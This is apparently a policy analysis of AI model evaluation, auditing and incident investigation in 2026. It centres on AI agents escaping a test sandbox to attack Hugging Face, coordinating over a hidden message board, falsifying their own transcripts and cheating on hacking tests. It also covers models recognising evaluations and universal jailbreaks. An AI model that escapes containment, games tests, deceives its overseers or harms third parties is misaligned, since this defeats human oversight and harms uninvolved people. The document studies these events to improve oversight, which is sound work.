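CAISI combined the results with a method from educational testing, called item response theory. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance of success depends on the difference:

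P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

On CAISI's scale, a lead of 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek 800, so on a task that DeepSeek would solve half the time, Opus would succeed about three times in four.

CAISI is an American agency judging a Chinese competitor, so it may also have had an interest in the result. It fixed the tests in advance and published margins of error, which makes the finding more credible. But PortBench is CAISI's own secret test, so nobody outside the agency can rerun it.

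CAISI also disagreed with Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7 percent. CAISI did accept that GLM-5.2 was probably the best at coding among open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download.

Britain and the United States also test models together. They published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the Chinese model scored 32.2 percent overall, while leading American models averaged 76.2 percent. The agencies didn't name the American models, so the public can't use the result to judge any one of them.

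Capability scores can be too high because models cheat. All five frontier models that AISI checked cheated in some of its hacking tests without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports cheating rates over 475 runs per model, from 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. If the runs were independent, the 95 percent confidence intervals for these two models are about 5 to 10 percent and 11 to 17 percent, so their rates probably differ, but most of the other models are too close to rank.

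The models didn't reliably disclose cheating when UK AISI asked about it, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. CAISI found similar behaviour by searching its old test logs with a language model and having people confirm the flagged cases. Some models had found the solutions elsewhere, and others had tricked the grading software. A reviewer therefore needs the transcripts (the full records of each run) as well as the scores.

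### Testing with safeguards off

A model that refuses a dangerous task may still be able to do it. For its capability tests, CAISI used versions of three American models without their usual external filters. In ExploitBench, one of these tests, models try to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Mythos Preview earned 57.2 percent of the available points, Opus 4.8 earned 38.1 percent and GLM-5.2 earned 21.4 percent. The American models still had the refusals their developers trained into them, so even without the filters, their scores may understate what they can do.

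CAISI tested safeguards separately, on the publicly available versions of the models. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but never refused in ten longer tasks that required it to develop an attack. Its safeguards seem to respond more to how a request sounds than to what the model is doing. A test with only openly malicious requests would have made the safeguards look strong.

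Reviewers can also measure how long a skilled attacker takes to defeat a model's safeguards. AISI's testers took minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's rules, in one generation of models and several hours in the next, about 40 times as long, according to the British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. They still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

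Giving a powerful model more freedom makes a test both more informative and more dangerous. In July 2026 AISI tested the hacking skills of seven models in 122 runs with internet access. Claude Mythos 5, running without the hacking safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, accounted for 43 of those runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of those 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it sent malicious code to a stranger's software project, then posed as other people to push for the code's approval.

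Nine runs out of 43 is 21 percent, with a 95 percent range of about 11 to 35 percent. That rate doesn't apply to ordinary customers, who get a different model and different tasks. The instructions for some of AISI's tasks also mistakenly prohibited the only intended solution. In seven of the ten Mythos 5 runs with these instructions, the model tried to attack the forbidden route anyway, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

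### Records, interviews and evaluators on site

Testing a finished model can't show what an earlier version did inside the company. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during hacking tests. It had found them by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling records for the evaluation non-profit METR, Anthropic noticed a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

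Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those and found no other case as serious. The search was thorough, but Anthropic chose which transcripts to include and used its own model to judge them. An outside investigator would want to set the scope of the search and read a random sample of the transcripts that the first pass didn't flag. METR used its access to records to investigate the Hugging Face attack.

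Interviews can explain decisions that logs don't record. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report from 29 September that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A log might show which version ran and who approved it, but not who had objected. Interviewers need to speak to employees without their managers present and compare these accounts with emails and other documents from the time.

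Permanent evaluators inside a company, such as those proposed in the SAFE AI Act, could hear objections before the decision and ask for another test while engineers can still make changes. Regulators can reduce the risk that these evaluators adopt the company's views by rotating them regularly, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does by limiting how long its resident inspectors stay at one plant. Even with unlimited access, a few evaluators can't read billions of agent runs, so they would depend on sampling and software.

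### What a test without failures establishes

Suppose a model misbehaves with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, a reviewer sets that chance at 5 percent and solves for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If 300 trials produce no failures, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is about 1 percent. The true rate may be zero, but if it were above 1 percent, 300 trials would produce no failures less than one time in twenty. Lowering the limit to 0.01 percent takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6 percent.

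A reviewer who can run 100 trials at once would need 12.5 days to run 30,000 trials if each takes an hour, which would fit into the 30-day American review window, but 300 days if each takes a day. A limit of 1 in 10,000 on the failure rate may not be enough for agents, because a developer that ran a billion tasks could still have 100,000 failures.

Repeating the same few tasks doesn't help as much as the formula suggests. If 300 trials consist of 30 tasks with ten attempts each, and a model either always or never misbehaves on a given task, the reviewer has only 30 independent trials. The upper limit on the share of tasks that cause misbehavior is then nearly 10 percent. The tasks also have to resemble those the model will be given in use, or the result applies only to the test.

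Sampling records can reveal a common failure, but a reviewer looking for a handful of break-ins needs a targeted search. If an investigator read 300 of the roughly 472 million transcripts that Anthropic's first pass left unflagged and found nothing wrong, up to 1 percent of the full set, or about 4.7 million transcripts, could still contain a problem.

### When the model suspects a test

The calculation assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use, which is getting harder to defend. In one test by UK AISI, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported this figure in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), and UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the research.

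In the worst case, the model suspects a test in 96 percent of trials and behaves perfectly in all of them, so only the other 4 percent show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one. A reviewer who runs 300 trials and finds no problems then has only 12 trials' worth of evidence about that behavior.

| Clean trials | Upper limit if every trial is informative | Upper limit if 4 percent are informative |
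|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 22% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.25% |
| 750,000 | 0.0004% | 0.01% |

The last column gives an upper limit on the failure rate when the model doesn't suspect a test. This limit is a worst case because a model that considers whether it is being tested may decide it isn't, or may behave the same way regardless. If the model suspected a test just as often in ordinary use, its good behaviour would carry over, at least until it learned to tell tests from ordinary use. But a model can also recognise a test without saying so in writing, so some of the remaining 4 percent of trials may also be uninformative.

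Anthropic has tried to measure this. Its investigators use tools that read the model's internal states, and a second model judges whether awareness of a test influenced a concrete choice. cheema reports that the second model found such influence in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts in Anthropic's behavioural audit, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. The 43 percent and AISI's 96 percent come from different tests and measure different things. Neither shows how much worse the model would behave if it were sure nobody was testing it, which is what a reviewer most needs to know.

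To check whether a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, developers can suppress the internal signs of that awareness and run the test again. Outside reviewers need access to the model's internals to do the same. With ordinary access, they can build tests from real tasks, or compare runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't. That comparison is imperfect because the runs without a mention may involve easier tasks.

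After the July incident, Anthropic and AISI each found that newer models behaved much better than Mythos 5 in similar situations, but their disagreement about why remains unresolved. Anthropic suggested that better training may have contributed, but AISI couldn't rule out that the models had recognised the evaluation, according to XenoSpectrum. Both explanations fit the results but have very different implications for how the models will behave in use.

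Bad behaviour in a test is better evidence than good behaviour. A developer can object that its model misbehaved only because it thought the victims were simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI recreated the July evaluation and found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing this. It also frequently attacked in situations where it told them, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This advice is sound because a model that mistakes real people for simulated ones is also dangerous.

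The problem is likely to grow. *Loss of Oversight*, published in May by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how auditing, monitoring and investigation may become harder. By December, AISI's tests indicated that many of the properties that let people oversee models were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

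### Who chooses, pays and later employs the auditor

Outside reviewers often have more credibility than developers but less access to the evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes giving independent auditors deep, secure access to non-public information. But access usually depends on the company's goodwill, so these auditors may be less independent than they appear.

When a developer chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor can lose a client by reporting bad news. Financial auditors have faced similar conflicts of interest. In 2000, the year before the energy company Enron collapsed, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned more from consulting for Enron than from auditing it. A 2002 American law made a public company's board committee, instead of its managers, responsible for hiring its financial auditor. The law also barred auditors from selling most other services to the companies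 they audit.

In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned pollution auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. They reported in 2013 that these auditors were more truthful than auditors the factories chose and paid themselves, and that the factories they audited then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show that payment alone made the difference. A similar fund for AI, with contributions from all frontier developers, would be easy to set up because there are so few developers.

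Even a well-paid and honest auditor can examine only what the audit's scope includes. The developer may offer one model and hold back another, or leave out internal use. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released the model in September 2026 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. Because AISI didn't receive the model before release, its independence was of no use in this case.

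A developer needs time to correct factual errors and remove dangerous details before an auditor publishes, but it doesn't need a veto over the conclusions, which would let it block the auditor's warnings. AISI's analysis of the July incident was independent in this respect, since it appeared on the same day as Anthropic's and gave a less flattering explanation of why newer models had improved.

Auditors may also hope to work for the developer later, or have colleagues who already do. People move to developers easily. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report on SB 53, had contributors who have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI. The American accounting law requires members of an audit team to wait a year before taking senior financial jobs at the company they audited. AI auditors could follow the same rule, but a much longer ban might discourage the few people who can do the work.

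Federal guidance in October urged developers to work with independent external auditors. Johnson reports that critics think Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few small organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why they don't use established security firms. Those firms know more about investigating break-ins, but many have less experience with models that cheat or recognise when they are being tested. They may also want to sell other services to the developers. A joint team from both kinds of organisation would make more sense than choosing one.

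Government testers can have conflicts too. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale, a private company, built DualChem through a partnership with CAISSI. The test is meant to help agencies judge the chemical risks of AI models. Meta, which develops AI models, bought 49 percent of Scale in 2025. An agency that used DualChem on Meta's models should say who built the test, though Meta's stake doesn't make it biased.

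### The White House accord and levels of assurance

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It calls for four layers of controls and audits, described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The last column of the table lists points that are unclear from both Mascellino's and Basu's accounts of the text.

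| Layer | Who does the work | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on a model's abilities and alignment during training and use | The developer's staff | Which tests and danger thresholds to use |
| Checks that these controls work and that staff fix problems | An internal team | Whether the team can stop a release |
| Outside assessment of whether the controls work | An independent external auditor or evaluator | Who chooses and pays it, what it may see and whether it may publish |
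| Oversight of the controls, audits and repairs | An independent committee of the board | Whether anyone outside the company sees the reports |

The design resembles the way large companies already check their accounts. A board committee that hears from the auditor directly is harder for managers to mislead. If that committee also hired the auditor and set its fee, that would reduce the conflict of interest over payment. But directors owe their duties to the company, and three of the design's four layers are inside the company.

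The outside auditor also has a narrow task. The auditor assesses whether the company's controls work, so a weak control that works as designed could pass. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, so the companies being audited would write the rules for their own audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes meaningful standards, with strong incentives to comply, as a precondition for auditing.

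The accord creates no new legal requirement. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described it as only "a start". The accord will help a government review mainly if officials obtain the auditors' reports.

Officials would also need to know how deep each audit went. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels to describe this. At higher levels, auditors verify more of the company's statements directly rather than trusting them. The aim is to be confident enough to rule out deliberate deception as well as honest mistakes. Auditors who rely on documents chosen by the developer can find errors, for example, but they can't rule out that the company withheld evidence of the worst ones.

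Under this scheme, if two developers both truthfully say that an outsider audited them, officials can see that one audit was much more thorough than the other. The accord doesn't distinguish between such audits. The levels measure confidence in the audit's findings, not the model's safety, so an audit at the highest level could show with high confidence that a model is dangerous.

Deeper audits cost more, and if only careful developers pay for them, their rivals gain a cost advantage. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges this and argues for wide participation. It also recommends more thorough audits for more capable models. Even a thorough audit soon goes out of date if it is done only once, before release.

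### Developers' concerns about secrecy and security

Developers have good reasons to limit reviewers' access. An auditor who works for several developers could reveal one's training methods to another, even by accident. Every extra person with access to a model's weights is another target for spies. Some details of how a model might help someone make a biological weapon are dangerous to write down, and logs contain customers' private data.

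Most of these concerns are about where the evidence goes, not whether anyone may look at it. Auditors can read sensitive documents on the company's premises and leave with notes that the company has checked only for secrets. They can query a model without holding its weights. A government can receive the full account of a biological risk while the public gets a summary. These measures can't stop an auditor from remembering a clever idea, so developers may reasonably want contracts that bar auditors from advising their rivals for a time.

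Governments also have secrets to protect, such as hidden test questions. If they send these to a model on the developer's servers, the developer may be able to read them. CAISI avoided this with GLM-5.2 by downloading the model and running it on servers it controlled, but it can't do that with models whose weights are secret. For those, the developer can promise not to keep the questions, or both sides can use a sealed system in which neither can copy what the other puts in. Both solutions need an independent security check.

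The July incident gives developers their strongest argument, because it shows that an outside test can harm third parties. UK AISI paused its most dangerous hacking evaluations. With help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, it then tightened controls on internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs its tests. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluations.

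Agents also escaped from tests that developers ran themselves, so keeping the tests in-house would not have removed the danger. A reasonable rule would hold every tester to the same containment standard, whether the tester works for a government, a contractor or the developer. It would also require someone other than the tester to inspect the test environment before a dangerous run.

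## The 2026 Hugging Face break-in: what each authority learned, and from whom

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 also began as a hacking test. OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could attack software, with the filters that normally restrain them switched off. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, and the other was an internal research model trained to be unusually persistent. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sealed environment, but some reached the internet, found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed there, and broke into the company's live systems between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing server units and downloaded four private code repositories.

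### Who knew what, and when

| Date in 2026 | Who | What they learned | From whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 26 May | A team inside OpenAI | Agents were leaving one another messages and reaching the internet without permission | Its own observation |
| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call staff | Agents in a hacking test were probing the research network | OpenAI's security monitoring |
| 5 July | OpenAI's incident responders | Agents had taken administrator control of an internal software store | An outage and an alert |
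| By 13 July | Hugging Face | An intruder was in its systems | Its own detection |
| 16 July | The public | An autonomous attacker had breached Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face | The intruder was probably OpenAI's agents | Each other's records |
| 21 July | The public | The same | OpenAI |
| By August | EU officials | OpenAI's account of the attack | OpenAI |
| 26 August | The public | The missed warnings and the number of agents | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research |

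OpenAI had three warnings before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that after the second, staff traced the activity to the test and decided not to stop it. After the third, OpenAI took the software store offline, blocked the route the agents had used and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. OpenAI had the records, but the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents had not grasped the importance of the agents' message board, and by the next day agents had built a new one.

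Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down without knowing who was behind it. In its first public alert, the company warned that the breach had exposed internal datasets and credentials, according to ITPro's *An unprecedented cyber incident*. On 17 July OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attacker had affected OpenAI's data.

Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity in its own research systems, which its agents were by then also attacking. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials, and that it had found an OpenAI address and the same storage account in its own investigation. OpenAI made the connection nine days after the first break-in and 23 days after the June alert.

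What US federal bodies learned is mostly unknown. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, but the spokesperson did not name them. Mission Local reported that members of Congress demanded key records "to little avail". The FTC has not published what it received in response to its October subpoenas. The federal review of new models would probably not have helped, because OpenAI says it never intended to release the research model and so had no reason to submit it.

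### OpenAI's report and METR's investigation

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, at the same time as an outside investigation by two staff members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, both AI safety non-profits. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the investigators' access in unusual detail.

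OpenAI set the period, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with the investigators on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had contributed. The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI supplied computing worth about $400,000. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators kept the right to outline their terms, and stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report mentions.

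The investigators could request data from OpenAI but not retrieve it from its systems themselves. On their first two-day visit they received about 280 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They suspected that these left out most of the activity. OpenAI repeated their analysis and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of it. OpenAI invited them back twice, and on the third visit it supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had, chosen by a simple, transparent search. In all, they examined about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, and spoke to nine researchers in some depth.

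To test the final collection, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent behind each one. They found the agent in the collected transcripts for 99 of the messages, which gives a 95 percent interval of about 95 to nearly 100 percent for the share of messages whose agent was in the collection. The larger collection also changed the findings, because the investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. A report based on the first selection would have missed this.

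The test could not show whether agents had deleted messages before OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. By then, agents had gained control of the system that held the board. The investigators thought tampering unlikely but could not rule it out.

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined the attack. Only one or two agents had previously been thought responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The research model accounted for roughly 95 percent of the agents and GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest. A few agents briefly considered alerting a human, but the investigators found none that did.

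Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their answers would be scored, not to steal the answers to the test, as early accounts had suggested. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and within hours they had worked out how to generate the correct answers by cheating. But they expected an automatic scorer to read their transcripts and reject those answers, so they wanted to find out how it worked. OpenAI wasn't using such a scorer, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

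At least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, contained falsified records of what an agent had done. The falsifications that the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, and the agents' written reasoning was about fooling the scorer, not people. This is only mildly reassuring, because more skilful falsifications would be harder to find. The investigators also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, to read most of the material. It made errors and often adopted the perspective of the agents it was reviewing. In one case, it did not state explicitly that an agent had acted maliciously in submitting code to Hugging Face under an innocent description.

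The two reports answer different questions:

| | OpenAI's technical report | METR and Redwood's investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Period | April to late July | 26 June to 13 July, with almost all the data from 7 July onward |
| Evidence | OpenAI's own systems, and exchanges with Hugging Face and other companies | Transcripts, message-board entries and interviews that OpenAI provided |
| Main subject | Which systems the agents breached, how OpenAI responded and what it will change | What the agents did, how they cooperated and why |
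| Control over the text | OpenAI | The investigators, subject to OpenAI's redactions |

The accounts also differ on at least one detail. OpenAI says that an agent found 14 valid Hugging Face credentials on the morning of 10 July, while METR and Redwood say it found two working ones. They may be counting different things. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and confirming its claims was outside their remit, so nobody reconciled the figures. Hugging Face issued the credentials and could probably explain the difference.

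The agreement did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the breach went or how the company handled it. It also excluded whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators could not run the research model, which OpenAI had locked away. Even within the agreed period, they could not explain why many agents, including those coordinating the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. They suspect that something outside the agents ended the runs.

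Some readers objected to the word "independent". One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* argued that a company that can redact a report and refuse future access has broad control over it. That describes the terms fairly, but the commenter goes too far in denying that the report was independent "in any sense". The investigators chose their methods, pressed successfully for better data and published findings that embarrassed OpenAI. They controlled much of the content, while OpenAI controlled the scope and made the final decisions about confidential material.

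### California: no report, then a lawsuit

At a state hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The attack had injured nobody and caused far less damage than the law's definition of a catastrophe requires, so it could have been reportable only under the category for a model that deceives its developer.

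Officials ruled on the threshold before the best evidence on deception was public. Snow spoke 16 days before METR and Redwood published their evidence of falsified transcripts. That evidence strengthens the case that agents tried to deceive OpenAI, since the scorer they hoped to fool would have been OpenAI's. It doesn't clearly satisfy the law, because the falsifications were small experiments and the law requires an increase in catastrophic risk, which is debatable here.

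A report would not have informed the public in any case, because the contents of incident reports are closed to public records requests and the Office will produce its first summary of them in 2027 (CalMatters, 2025). State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. It would also have required annual outside audits, which might have examined the warnings that METR and Redwood had to leave aside.

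California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation, and on 16 November the state sued OpenAI. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The lawsuit doesn't contradict the Office's decision, because a company can be liable for an event it had no duty to report.

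The warnings of May, June and early July are central to the case because of the claim that OpenAI could have foreseen the attack. If the case goes ahead, the state can demand internal documents and question employees under oath about why the tests continued. OpenAI has already conceded in its report that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

### The European Union: an insufficient disclosure

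OpenAI and Anthropic both informed EU officials about their agents' unauthorised activity, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). Developers had been required to report serious incidents since August 2025, but the AI Office could not compel them to answer questions until 2 August 2026, three weeks after the attack. The Next Web reported that the Office's enforcement unit had 36 people at that point.

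Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Office has not published its reasons, but its questions suggest what was missing. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said its requests to developers covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. The security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

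The Commission also wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected EU-based organisations, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Readers could not fully answer the second question from OpenAI's public report, because it calls one of the services that the agents used "Organization 1" without naming it.

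In a separate case in May, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages. OpenAI later filed an incident report. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said such reports must be "quite precise and accurate" about the measures a company plans to take, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

Whether EU law required a report on the Hugging Face break-in is still in dispute. There is disagreement over the Act's definition of a serious incident, and some lawyers also argue that the Act's exemption for research and testing excludes the attack altogether.

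The exemption argument is strongest for the research model, if OpenAI never meant to put it on the market. It is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. OpenAI says one GPT-5.6 agent ran code in Hugging Face's production systems and others read private data. OpenAI could reply that these agents ran in a test configuration without the product's safeguards, and it is unclear whether that matters under the Act. But it would be odd if a developer could avoid the law by removing a commercial model's safeguards before using it to attack someone else's servers.

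The Commission may not need to settle the question. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, which would breach a different duty. Legally, the Commission's inquiries used only the first of the AI Office's three escalating powers, which Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* sets out, though news reports in October called the inquiries an investigation, as in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In early December the Commission said it was still assessing both companies' replies. Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or in January.

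### Which facts had a second source

| Fact | Support beyond OpenAI's word |
|---|---|
| An intruder broke into Hugging Face's production systems in July | Hugging Face's own records |
| The intruder was a group of OpenAI's agents | Matching credentials, an OpenAI address and a storage account in Hugging Face's investigation |
| The internal software store had previously unknown flaws | JFrog, which makes the software, worked with OpenAI to reproduce them |
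| About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack | METR and Redwood's count, from records that OpenAI supplied |
| Agents falsified some of their transcripts | METR and Redwood's analysis of the same records |
| OpenAI never intended to release the research model | None published |
| What staff knew in May, on 27 June and on 5 July, and why testing continued | None published |
| What agents did in OpenAI's own systems on 19 July | None published |
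| The attack had no effect on OpenAI's customer data | None published |

METR and Redwood gave the public a second analysis of the agents' behaviour, but they worked from the same records OpenAI used. If OpenAI's systems had failed to record a group of agents, both reports could have missed it. Hugging Face's evidence is stronger on this point because it came from machines that OpenAI didn't own. CrowdStrike, a security company hired to help OpenAI's lawyers, validated what OpenAI calls key findings, but OpenAI's report doesn't list them.

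The EU exemption may depend on whether OpenAI intended to release the research model. In July, OpenAI called it "an even more capable pre-release model" in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026). In August, the company called it an internal prototype "not intended for release". Both descriptions could be honest, since plans change and "pre-release" is a loose term. Internal planning documents from before the attack would show which is more accurate.

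A mandatory independent investigation could have obtained those documents. It could also have started in May instead of late June, questioned the staff who let the test continue, and found out what stopped the agents on 12 July. Investigators with the power to demand records from Hugging Face, JFrog and the cloud companies involved could have checked OpenAI's logs against those records. They could have tested the research model in a secure facility and decided for themselves how much of the report to keep confidential.

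METR had already called for independent researchers to investigate the most serious incidents, or at least review the company's own investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A legal power to investigate would have drawbacks. METR and Redwood published within five weeks of agreeing terms, partly because OpenAI's researchers spoke openly to them. Employees who expect their answers to reach a prosecutor may say less, and an official inquiry could take a year or more. The amount of evidence would also strain a public agency. Three experts spent about $400,000 on computing to review roughly a week of agent activity, and still had to trust software to do most of the reading.
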